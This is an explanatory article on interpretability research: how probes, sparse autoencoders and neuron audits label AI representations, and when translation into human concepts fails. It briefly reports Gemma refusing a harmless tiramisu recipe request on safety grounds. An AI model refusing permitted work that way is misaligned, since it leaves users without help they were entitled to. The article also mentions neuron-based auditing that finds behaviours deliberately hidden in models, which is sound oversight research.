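# When interpretability research should stop translating unfamiliar AI representations into human concepts

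## What it means to translate an AI representation

Interpretability research studies how a trained AI system arrives at its outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers record the numbers that a neural network computes while it handles an input, look for patterns among them, and change those patterns to see what happens to the output. They usually report the results in ordinary language, for instance "this part of the network responds to Russian". Such a statement translates the network's internal code into human concepts. The translation can fail because the code comes from training rather than a programmer, and training rewards good predictions whether or not a person could name the intermediate steps. When a pattern is hard to describe, a researcher has to decide whether to keep looking for words or to stop.

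### Activations, representations and features

Most of this research concerns large language models, networks that take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on lists of numbers and passes new lists on. An activation is the list a network holds at one layer while it processes one piece of input. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has sixteen layers, and the main processing block in each outputs 2,048 numbers per token. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers exactly. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain, with an electrode on every neuron, and still being unable to predict how the brain will respond to something new.

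A representation is a pattern in activations that reliably tracks something and that the network uses in its computation. If activations differ between Russian and English text but the rest of the network doesn't use the difference, the difference isn't a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from the philosopher Harding, including that the system must use the information to perform its task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt Harding's criteria, which also require that a representation can be wrong. If a pattern stands for Russian, it should be able to activate by mistake on a Bulgarian sentence, and that error should help explain a mistake in the output.

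A feature is a single unit of representation that some method picks out, such as one neuron or one direction in the space of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires that a feature be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. It defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. A concept need not have a natural human description, so by this definition a network can have concepts that nobody has named.

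### How researchers find a feature and test it

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Llama 3.2 1B represents the fact that a text is in Russian. The researcher could train a simple classifier, called a probe, by running Russian and non-Russian sentences through the model, saving the activation x from one layer for each sentence, and fitting a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for Russian and negative for everything else. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the information is present in the activations, but the network may or may not use it. The researcher also needed the category "Russian" to label the sentences, which is why Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, count probes among the methods that mostly find things people already have names for.

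A sparse autoencoder needs no such category in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of x:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is the same direction for every input, and training pushes x̂ towards x. The list has to be long because networks seem to use overlapping directions to store more features than they have neurons (superposition). As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

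Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied sparse autoencoders to Llama 3.2 1B. Each layer had 131,072 features, at most 32 of which could be active on any one token. They ran text in fifteen languages through the model and looked for features specific to one language. To qualify, a feature had to fire on more than a tenth of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the examples in that language, and less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified, and some of these were specific to Russian.

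The labels came from another language model, GPT-4.1. Andrylie and colleagues showed it the forty passages on which a feature fired most strongly and asked for a description. A model then predicted, from the description alone, whether the feature would fire on further examples. It was right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. "Russian language" is a convenient name for a family of features whose individual descriptions are narrower. The descriptions mention word parts, prefixes and connectors in layers 4 and 6, and stems, case, tense and aspect in layers 7 to 12.

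Besides observing activations, researchers can intervene by deliberately changing them. Steering adds a feature's direction d to the activation x, giving x + αd, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along d. When Andrylie and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt and steered with its Russian features, one output began as an English request for a Python script and switched to Russian halfway through. Stronger steering produced the target language more often, but also more incoherent text. Because they steered with many features at once, the result is evidence of the group's effect but provides little evidence about any single feature. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "self-repair", in which other components take over the function of the part that researchers switched off, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the feature was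 unused.

### The two claims in a label

Labelling a unit in a model implies predictions about it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two claims. The observational claim is that the unit is active on all the inputs the label describes and on no others. The causal claim is that the named concept affects the model's behaviour through the unit. In the paper's example, a neuron is labelled "years between 2000 and 2003". To test the causal claim, a researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaces the neuron's value with the one it had for a different year, and checks whether the answer changes to match.

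Labeling a feature "Russian language" would mean claiming that it fires only on Russian, that adding it pushes the output towards Russian, and that removing it damages the model's Russian but not its other languages. The evidence on removal is good but uneven. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested ten languages, not including Russian, and found that ablating the top two features for a language raised the model's prediction error mainly on text in that language. Andrylie and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they suppressed features in their own set. On a reasoning test, however, their labels were a poor guide to what suppression would do. When they suppressed the Russian features in every layer, accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent on English questions, which the label "Russian language" gives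 no reason to expect, and only from 60 to 56 percent on Russian questions. The Russian score had little room to fall, since guessing gives about 50 percent. When they suppressed the features only in the middle layers, accuracy in both languages hardly changed.

A label can also fit the passages on which a single feature fires but misdescribe what the feature does when it is turned up. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in Qwen3-1.7B for which the passages that activate it most strongly support the label "AI self-disclaimer". When asked about its identity, the unsteered model produced a disclaimer 87.5 percent of the time. Turning the feature up partway replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. Turning it up further eliminated the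 disclaimers. A feature in a second model, Gemma 2 2B, produced a cleaner switch, into a collective "we".

### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

Researchers call a representation unfamiliar or alien in at least four situations, and these leave very different amounts of hope for a translator.

A model can represent an ordinary concept in an unfamiliar form. Pierucci and colleagues cite work showing that language models can store the days of the week as points around a circle and use that circle in calendar arithmetic. Someone who inspected one direction at a time might find a unit that responds to Tuesday, somewhat to Wednesday, and to nothing else they could interpret. Someone who saw the whole circle would translate it as "day of the week".

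Other representations need a longer description because no single word captures them. Pierucci and colleagues imagine an intervention that makes both the first and fifteenth words of a reply more likely to contain the letter "a". That property has no name, but one sentence describes it completely.

People may also lack a concept that they could learn. Russian speakers must distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), while English speakers can call both "blue". English speakers already see the difference and only have to learn to treat it as a boundary. But a distinction that a model learned from patterns in millions of documents might take much more teaching.

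The remaining case, a distinction that no person could grasp even with unlimited teaching, is hypothetical. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that alters a program's result. A person would say that in each case "an expectation gets revised", but the imagined model groups the cases by a more exact relation that the phrase only approximates. Even in this example, someone who studied the relation for a year might come to grasp it. Their term "xeno-representation" covers any distinction without an adequate human concept, so it does not separate concepts that people lack today from concepts that people could never have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do separate them, reserving "alien concepts" for the untranslatable ones.

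### Three reasons a translation fails

A feature labelled "Russian language" might fail its tests by firing on some Bulgarian text, missing some Russian text, and having an odd effect when steered.

The tool may have picked out the wrong unit. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found that nearly all the features that fired on every sample of a given language also fired on random strings of tokens. Many were responding to things like punctuation and whitespace. Filtering out the features that fired on random tokens usually left fewer than five per language. A single feature can also be too small a unit. Deng and colleagues found that in some layers, ablating two French features together hurt the model's French more than the sum of the separate ablations, so neither can be called the model's only French feature. The concepts an autoencoder recovers also vary with its training text,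 as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adds that nothing in the method limits how similar two features may be. Several features can each look interpretable with no clear difference between them.

A feature may be sound even if its label is too coarse or false. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature labelled "belt" that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives examples of a false label and one that is too coarse. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, listed one feature as web development instructions, but text written to fit that description did not activate it at all, while text about the programming language Dart did. An automatic labeller described another feature as third-person singular verbs, but it was responding to the word "Hates"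 in film titles.

A representation may also fit no human concept. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) allows that some of what a network represents may be incomprehensible to people, but sets such content aside. Pierucci and colleagues take the possibility most seriously, and they treat whether it occurs in real models as an open empirical question.

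A researcher has the same evidence in all three situations: a list of passages on which the feature fires and a record of what interventions do. Räz, drawing on the philosopher Quine, points out that any such list is compatible with several meanings. In pictures where a person sees planes, the network may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Andrylie and colleagues found a feature in layer 8 that passed their test as specific to Japanese but was also strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. Forty passages are not enough to tell whether the autoencoder fused two features, whether the feature tracks a property of word endings that the two languages share and GPT-4.1 missed, or whether the shared property is one that linguists have no concept of.

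Better tests narrow down why a label fits poorly. Puri and colleagues score a label on four measures: clarity (whether text written from the label activates the feature), responsiveness (whether natural passages that fit the label activate it more than others do), purity (whether its strong activations occur only on such passages) and faithfulness (whether manipulating the feature puts more of the named concept into the output). The label "belt" scored low on clarity and high on responsiveness and purity, the pattern expected when a label is close but inexact. If a label captures a feature's main meaning but purity is still low, the unit probably has several meanings. But no pattern of scores shows that a feature lies beyond human concepts. Such a feature would score badly with every label anyone tried, and so might a badly chosen unit.

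Whether to stop translating depends on why the translation failed. A researcher who chose the wrong unit needs a different tool, and one with a poor label needs more examples or a better labeller. If they gave up in either case, they would miss an explanation they could have found. But if no human concept fits, continuing does harm. A method that must produce words, such as a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into prose, will produce them whatever the activation holds. The likely result is confabulation, a fluent but false claim that reads just like a finding.

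Researchers disagree about what to do with a representation that resists translation. Some would keep translating because they expect better tools to supply better units and labels. Others think people should learn new concepts from the model and coin words for them where necessary. Researchers can also describe a representation by its coordinates, its geometry or the procedure that isolates it (a designation) and leave its meaning open. Some would stop translating and rely on tests of whether a method works in practice.

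## The view that translation should continue with better tools

When a method fails to describe part of a model in words, the fault may lie with the method. Supporters of continued translation argue that researchers have already made the mistake of overlooking this once, on a large scale. By the early 2020s, many of them had concluded that individual neurons were too tangled to interpret, and built other tools to get around the problem. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons with better tools and reported that they could describe most of what they examined. Stopping too early is also harder to detect than continuing too long, because a researcher who stops generates no further evidence that could reveal the error. Continuing too long wastes effort and may produce some false labels, but later tests can catch them.

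### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In each layer, a language model computes an intermediate list of numbers before it produces the layer's output. Each position in that list is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation on a given token. The simplest way to translate a network would be to interpret one neuron at a time, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

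The standard explanation was superposition. A network with n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but if n is large it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can give each feature one of these overlapping directions at the price of a little interference. Even two neurons can hold three features:

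d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. When only feature 1 is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. When features 1 and 2 appear together, each of their readings drops to ½, so the arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together. The three features could therefore be unrelated, such as cats, legal contracts and the colour green. A researcher who looked only at the first neuron would see its activation go up for feature 1 and down for the other two. If networks work like this, the mix of features in a neuron reveals almost nothing about what any of them mean.

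Superposition made neurons seem like the wrong unit to study and gave researchers a reason to use sparse autoencoders, which try to recover the overlapping directions. But the autoencoders lost a lot of information, and researchers who relied on them could not label what was lost. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model's predictions usually became about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

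### A second look at the image model

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. He had helped produce that evidence in 2019, when he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to much of the field. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presented the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

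Part of the old confusion about neurons came from how researchers studied them. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how this happened with the cat-and-car neuron. The older technique searched for the synthetic image that would excite a neuron most. Because the training pictures contained so many cats and dogs, these images tended to fill with whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron was tracking. Cammarata's group kept the search close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for whatever pushed the neuron's activation furthest below zero. They concluded that the neuron responds to V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat, and that round things suppress it. "V shape" is a better translation than "cats and cars" partly because researchers can use it to predict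 how the neuron will respond to pictures that contain neither.

The 2019 circuit seemed to show a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. According to 高, the group now thinks these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which would include many photographed cars as well as dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the supposedly hidden combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with this structure.

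Better tools did not make the last layer of InceptionV1 interpretable, because the layer itself was messy. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he thinks made the later layers overflow. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes introduced since InceptionV1 to help deep layers learn. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judges 99 to 100 percent of those in the retrained version easy to interpret.

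He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. For instance, one neuron responded to cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, each neuron in the smaller networks should have responded to more unrelated things instead. 高 describes a more extreme version of the test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten were still interpretable. One replaced ten separate curve detectors and responded to curves and rings generally. This is good evidence against superposition in that layer, but early layers of image models mostly detect simple shapes, so there was less unrelated material to mix than in a late layer or a language model.

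The retraining result shows that a network of that size, trained on that data, need not be messy, but it doesn't give translators a tool for reading the messy networks they already have. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers came out messy again. Someone who has to assess an existing model can't change its architecture, though modern language models may already have the improvements that matter.

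### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it extends from what it already detects to something nearby, and then from there to something else. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These functions would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but watching it develop would show why one neuron has both. Even in the retrained original InceptionV1, he reports, the least legible neurons he could find were extending to nearby features rather than collecting arbitrary ones.

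If a neuron's mixed responses are offshoots, a translator should look for the path that connects them, because a longer label describing that path can be accurate. Under superposition, the mix is an accident of how features are packed into neurons, and a single label for it would be false.

The weakness is that a person with enough patience can find a path between almost any two things. Broccoli and yellow flowers are both plants, both grow in fields and both have roundish heads. If the researcher builds the path after seeing the responses, it may explain nothing. Researchers can test the path against checkpoints saved during training, which show whether the neuron passed through the intermediate steps in that order. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, which is encouraging but does not establish how often it fails.

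### How researchers score a label

A large model has far too many neurons for people to label by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labeling and applied their method to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about 300,000 neurons. A stronger model, GPT-4, read passages annotated with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short label. A model then received the label, without the activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The label's score was based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if the prediction rises and falls exactly as the neuron does and about 0 if the label doesn't help.

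Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so later researchers often use easier tests. In detection, a model uses the label to identify which passages contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, the passages have certain tokens marked, and the model uses the label to identify which markings are correct. All three methods test a label's observational claim but not its causal claim.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

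Cammarata writes that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the OpenAI project's most generous measure. That measure counted a neuron if its label scored above 0.7, which means the label explained roughly half the variation in the neuron's activations. He compares this with preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, while about 7 percent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

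The two numbers measure different things. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. If a neuron goes strongly positive for one topic and strongly negative for another, an audit of poles can yield two clean units where a score for the whole neuron would register a mixture. The 2023 score also penalised a label for each activation it predicted badly, whereas in the audit, a pole counts as clean if the things that activate it amount to one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on where the auditor sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. An auditor who treats those as part of the Trump concept will report a cleaner network than one who does not.

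So the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent reflects a newer model, better tools, a smaller unit and a test that is easier to satisfy. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from better tools until someone applies the 2023 score to Qwen3-32B or the new audit to GPT-2 XL.

Individual cases give clearer evidence that tools matter. One neuron fired on text about the *Titanic*, and the audit also assigned it some unrelated functions. Cammarata's group found that many of these were cases where the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the text before the neuron fired. A researcher who stopped at the tool's labels would have mistaken a limit of the tool for a property of the model.

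The unexplained 2 to 4 percent matters more than the 90 percent for deciding when to stop. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles remain unexplained. The percentage is consistent with two possibilities. These poles may be ordinary ones that a better tool could explain, as Cammarata's "not yet" implies, or they may be where unfamiliar concepts are concentrated.

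Other researchers responded coolly to the essay's larger claims, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report that draws on MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's workings. That estimate is compatible with the 90 percent figure, since a person can know what most of the parts respond to without knowing how they work together. Cammarata himself says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

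### What later tests on neurons found

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many processing blocks. For each input, they zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in those blocks, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and describe them.

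A judge model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, which reversed 73 percent of the damage they considered recoverable. Using the descriptions, the agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

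In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons make the model more likely to write. A neuron affects the rest of the network by adding a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fired both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron was adding "John", but its automatic label, which a model had written from the passages that activate it, did not mention the name.

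These results make neurons a much more promising unit than they seemed in 2023, but networks are still complex. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9 percent. Across 23 open models, the share needed fell with size within each family of conventional models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every label were perfect, a list of 286,000 labels would be too long for anyone to read as an explanation.

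Superposition may also survive in the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions there, where the need for compression is greatest, but not among neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, a translator could read most neurons directly but would still need something like an autoencoder for the activations that pass between layers.

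### Why networks might share human concepts

Better tools help only if the representations have translations to find. The main theoretical reason to expect them is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. It starts from the observation that most details of a physical system have no effect on anything far away. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, each with a position and a velocity. For someone predicting the reading on a gauge across the room a minute later, nearly all of that detail is useless, and a few quantities such as temperature and pressure are enough. In symbols, if X is the full state of the system, Y is something distant from it and f(X) is the short summary, then

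P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Once an observer knows the summary, the rest of X adds nothing to the prediction. Because the summary depends on the physics and not on the observer, many different systems that learn to predict the world should arrive at similar summaries. Wentworth also claims that everyday human concepts are largely summaries of this kind. If so, a network that predicts text about the world should learn many of the same concepts, and a researcher who finds an unlabeled representation has reason to expect that a human concept matches it.

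Some findings fit this picture. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects cases where the geometry of activations mirrors the structure of what they represent. Image models place colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness, and a genome model places the tree of life on a curved surface. But researchers recognised these patterns because people had already drawn the colour wheel and the tree of life, and a structure nobody had drawn would be much harder to notice. Agreement between separately trained models is evidence that they converge, but not that they converge on human concepts.

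Researchers disagree about whether features become more or less interpretable as models improve. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* cites a review's warning that features may become less interpretable as models grow larger and more complex, and notes that this contradicts the hypothesis. The hypothesis is also only about summaries of the world. A network may need intermediate quantities that help it calculate but correspond to nothing outside it, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect human counterparts for those.

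### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

By the usual measures, labels for an untrained network are often not much worse than labels for a trained one. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts a large gap, because it concerns what networks learn in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a Llama model write labels and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Labels scored near chance only in a control that represented each token with new random numbers every time it appeared.

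This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a high average score as proof that a translation succeeded. But the labels may not have been wrong. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a feature can still fire reliably on one particular word, and a label that names that word will be true. Heap and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may be faithfully describing this simple behaviour. The fuzzing score doesn't distinguish it from anything the model learned.

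Heap and colleagues did separate trained models from random ones with a different measurement, which calculated how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as it should if features there become more abstract, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. For supporters of better tools, replacing a weak test with a stronger one is how progress should look. Still, the gap between trained and random scores was clearer in small models than in the large ones researchers most want to understand.

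Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. They warn against assuming that tests which remove a neuron and measure the damage are safer because a random model's predictions are already worthless. Their title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They recommend testing every explanation against an explicit alternative, and a randomised copy of the model is an obvious one to include.

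### Labels that fail outside the examples behind them

Automatic labels are based on a sample of text and can fail on other text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* is named after one such failure. The two words share their first four letters, so the feature may be responding partly to spelling. The paper tried to reproduce Anthropic's best-known results with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. It succeeded in extracting features and steering with them, but the effects of steering were fragile and changed with the layer, strength and context.

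Defenders of translation can reply that a coffee feature that fires on coffins has a bad label or is a bad unit, and that either problem is a reason to improve the tools. This reply is fair for a single feature but less convincing as a general defence, because it can be made after any failure, and someone who always makes it could never learn that a representation has no translation. The coffee study recommends that researchers put more effort into predicting and controlling what models do and less into interpreting their internals.

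The same worry about samples applies to the neuron results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the purpose of interpretability was to anticipate behaviour in untested situations. A label that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary documents may add little to what a person could learn by reading them. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Unfamiliar representations, if they exist, would be more likely to show up on such inputs, so good results there would strengthen the case for continuing more than another high score on ordinary text.

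### Computation that may have no nameable parts

The objections so far don't rule out that perfect tools could label everything. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that they could. He questions what he calls the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network's whole computation consists of operations on features that it stores as directions, and each feature has a single meaning that a person could understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue of labelled features would then completely describe the model. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks store many interpretable things as directions.

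Smith's simplest counterexample is the counter in a computer program that repeats a step a fixed number of times. The counter has a definite job in the program, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or the output. If a network contained something similar, a labeller that compared the passages that activate it would find no common topic. Context also makes labelling difficult. In small language models, Smith found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural within one grammatical circuit, but the passages that activated them most strongly suggested something narrower.

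Work on neurons has partly answered this. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's function by which other neurons in the circuit drive it and which use its output, and treat the topics of the passages as secondary. A counter could be described well in those terms. The translator accepts that a short phrase cannot always convey the meaning and that a longer statement of the neuron's role may be needed.

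Smith's other argument is harder to answer with a better labeller. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he distinguishes what a system represents explicitly from what it only does. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and found better positions on one side. It ends up with an explicit record of its choice, but there may be no activation that represents the reason. A researcher can still explain the choice in ordinary words by describing the search, but not by translating a representation, and continuing to look for one would be a mistake however good the tools became. Smith thinks language models are unlikely to contain a literal search of this kind, and uses the case to show that a system can act for a reason it doesn't represent.

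Whether translation is enough depends on what a researcher wants from it. Smith allows that finding features may work well for finding particular examples of worrying behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide evidence for this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that others had deliberately hidden in models. But guaranteeing that a model contains nothing dangerous would require a complete catalogue of its features, and on Smith's account a model could pursue a goal without any feature that stands for it.

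## The view that people should learn new concepts from the model

A better tool can find a human concept for a representation only if people already have one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a Google DeepMind position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), argues that people often won't have one. It assumes that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and concludes that people should coin words for the machine's concepts and learn what they mean. On this view, a representation that resists translation is something to study. One group of researchers tried this approach by adding new words to language models and asking the models what the words meant. Another extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters.

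### The case for new vocabulary

Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding a model as a communication problem. Humans and machines share some concepts, but each also has concepts the other lacks, and these are hard to communicate about. Hewitt's group also expects the overlap to be smaller than it looks. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A researcher who calls it "sentiment" will tend to assume that it behaves like the human idea of sentiment. A new name, such as "sentiment-M" (M for machine), is a reminder that the two probably differ in ways nobody has yet examined.

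This is close to the opposite of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that networks and people will arrive at similar concepts. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap will widen once models outperform people, in answer to the objection that it will close by itself as models improve. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and which, they say, people have yet to understand. They also point to prompts in which changing one meaningless word changes the reply drastically. These examples show that models do things people can't explain, but a missing concept is only one possible cause. AlphaGo's move may have come from its search, as in Smith's example of AlphaZero.

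Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can convey anything a new word could. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this premise but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and could not build "houseboat" or "courthouse" from it. Their argument therefore does not depend on any concept being untranslatable, and it covers concepts that someone could explain in a paragraph as well as those that would take a year to learn. They also acknowledge that naming a concept does not mean that anyone understands it.

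### What makes a new word useful

On this view, a good word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one person's table would almost never apply, so nobody needs one. "Thing" applies to everything, so it conveys very little information. The recent words "doomscroll" and "vibe" fall in between, with "doomscroll" the more precise of the two.

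Hewitt and colleagues apply the same standard to interpretability. A complete account of every operation in a network has too much detail to be useful, like the word for the chairs. They note that biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but can't explain how it works. Testing only a model's inputs and outputs gives too little detail to predict what the model will do next. A useful word must also be one the learner can grasp. They borrow this condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose "zone of proximal development" covers what a person can do with help but not yet alone.

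The standard is sensible but hard to apply in advance. In a natural language, people find out whether a word is useful by using it for a while, and most new words don't catch on.

Two of their three demonstrations teach a human concept to a model. To control length, they took prompts such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words" and replaced "Ensure" with a new word, which they trained on answers that met the limit. On the test questions, Google's Gemma model never met the limits with the ordinary word, but met them much more often with the new one.

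For diversity, they trained a word on series of answers in which each answer differed from the ones before it. They then tested it by having Gemma guess a hidden whole number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random n times finds the number with probability

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

which is 69 percent after ten guesses and over 99 percent after forty. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after a hundred guesses its chance was only about 20 percent. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose steeply.

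The third demonstration goes from the model to people, the direction that matters for interpretability. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them. The researchers then trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, meant to capture what Gemma rates as good. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Gemma refused a request for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe on safety grounds, which is consistent with its often giving refusals its lowest scores. The word does carry some of Gemma's preferences, but a researcher could have discovered that Gemma scores refusals low by sorting the scores, without training a word.

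### How a model learns a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method much more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, using Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. When a token appears in a prompt, the model's first layer receives its embedding. The researchers added a token to the vocabulary and gave it a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, such as that of "single".

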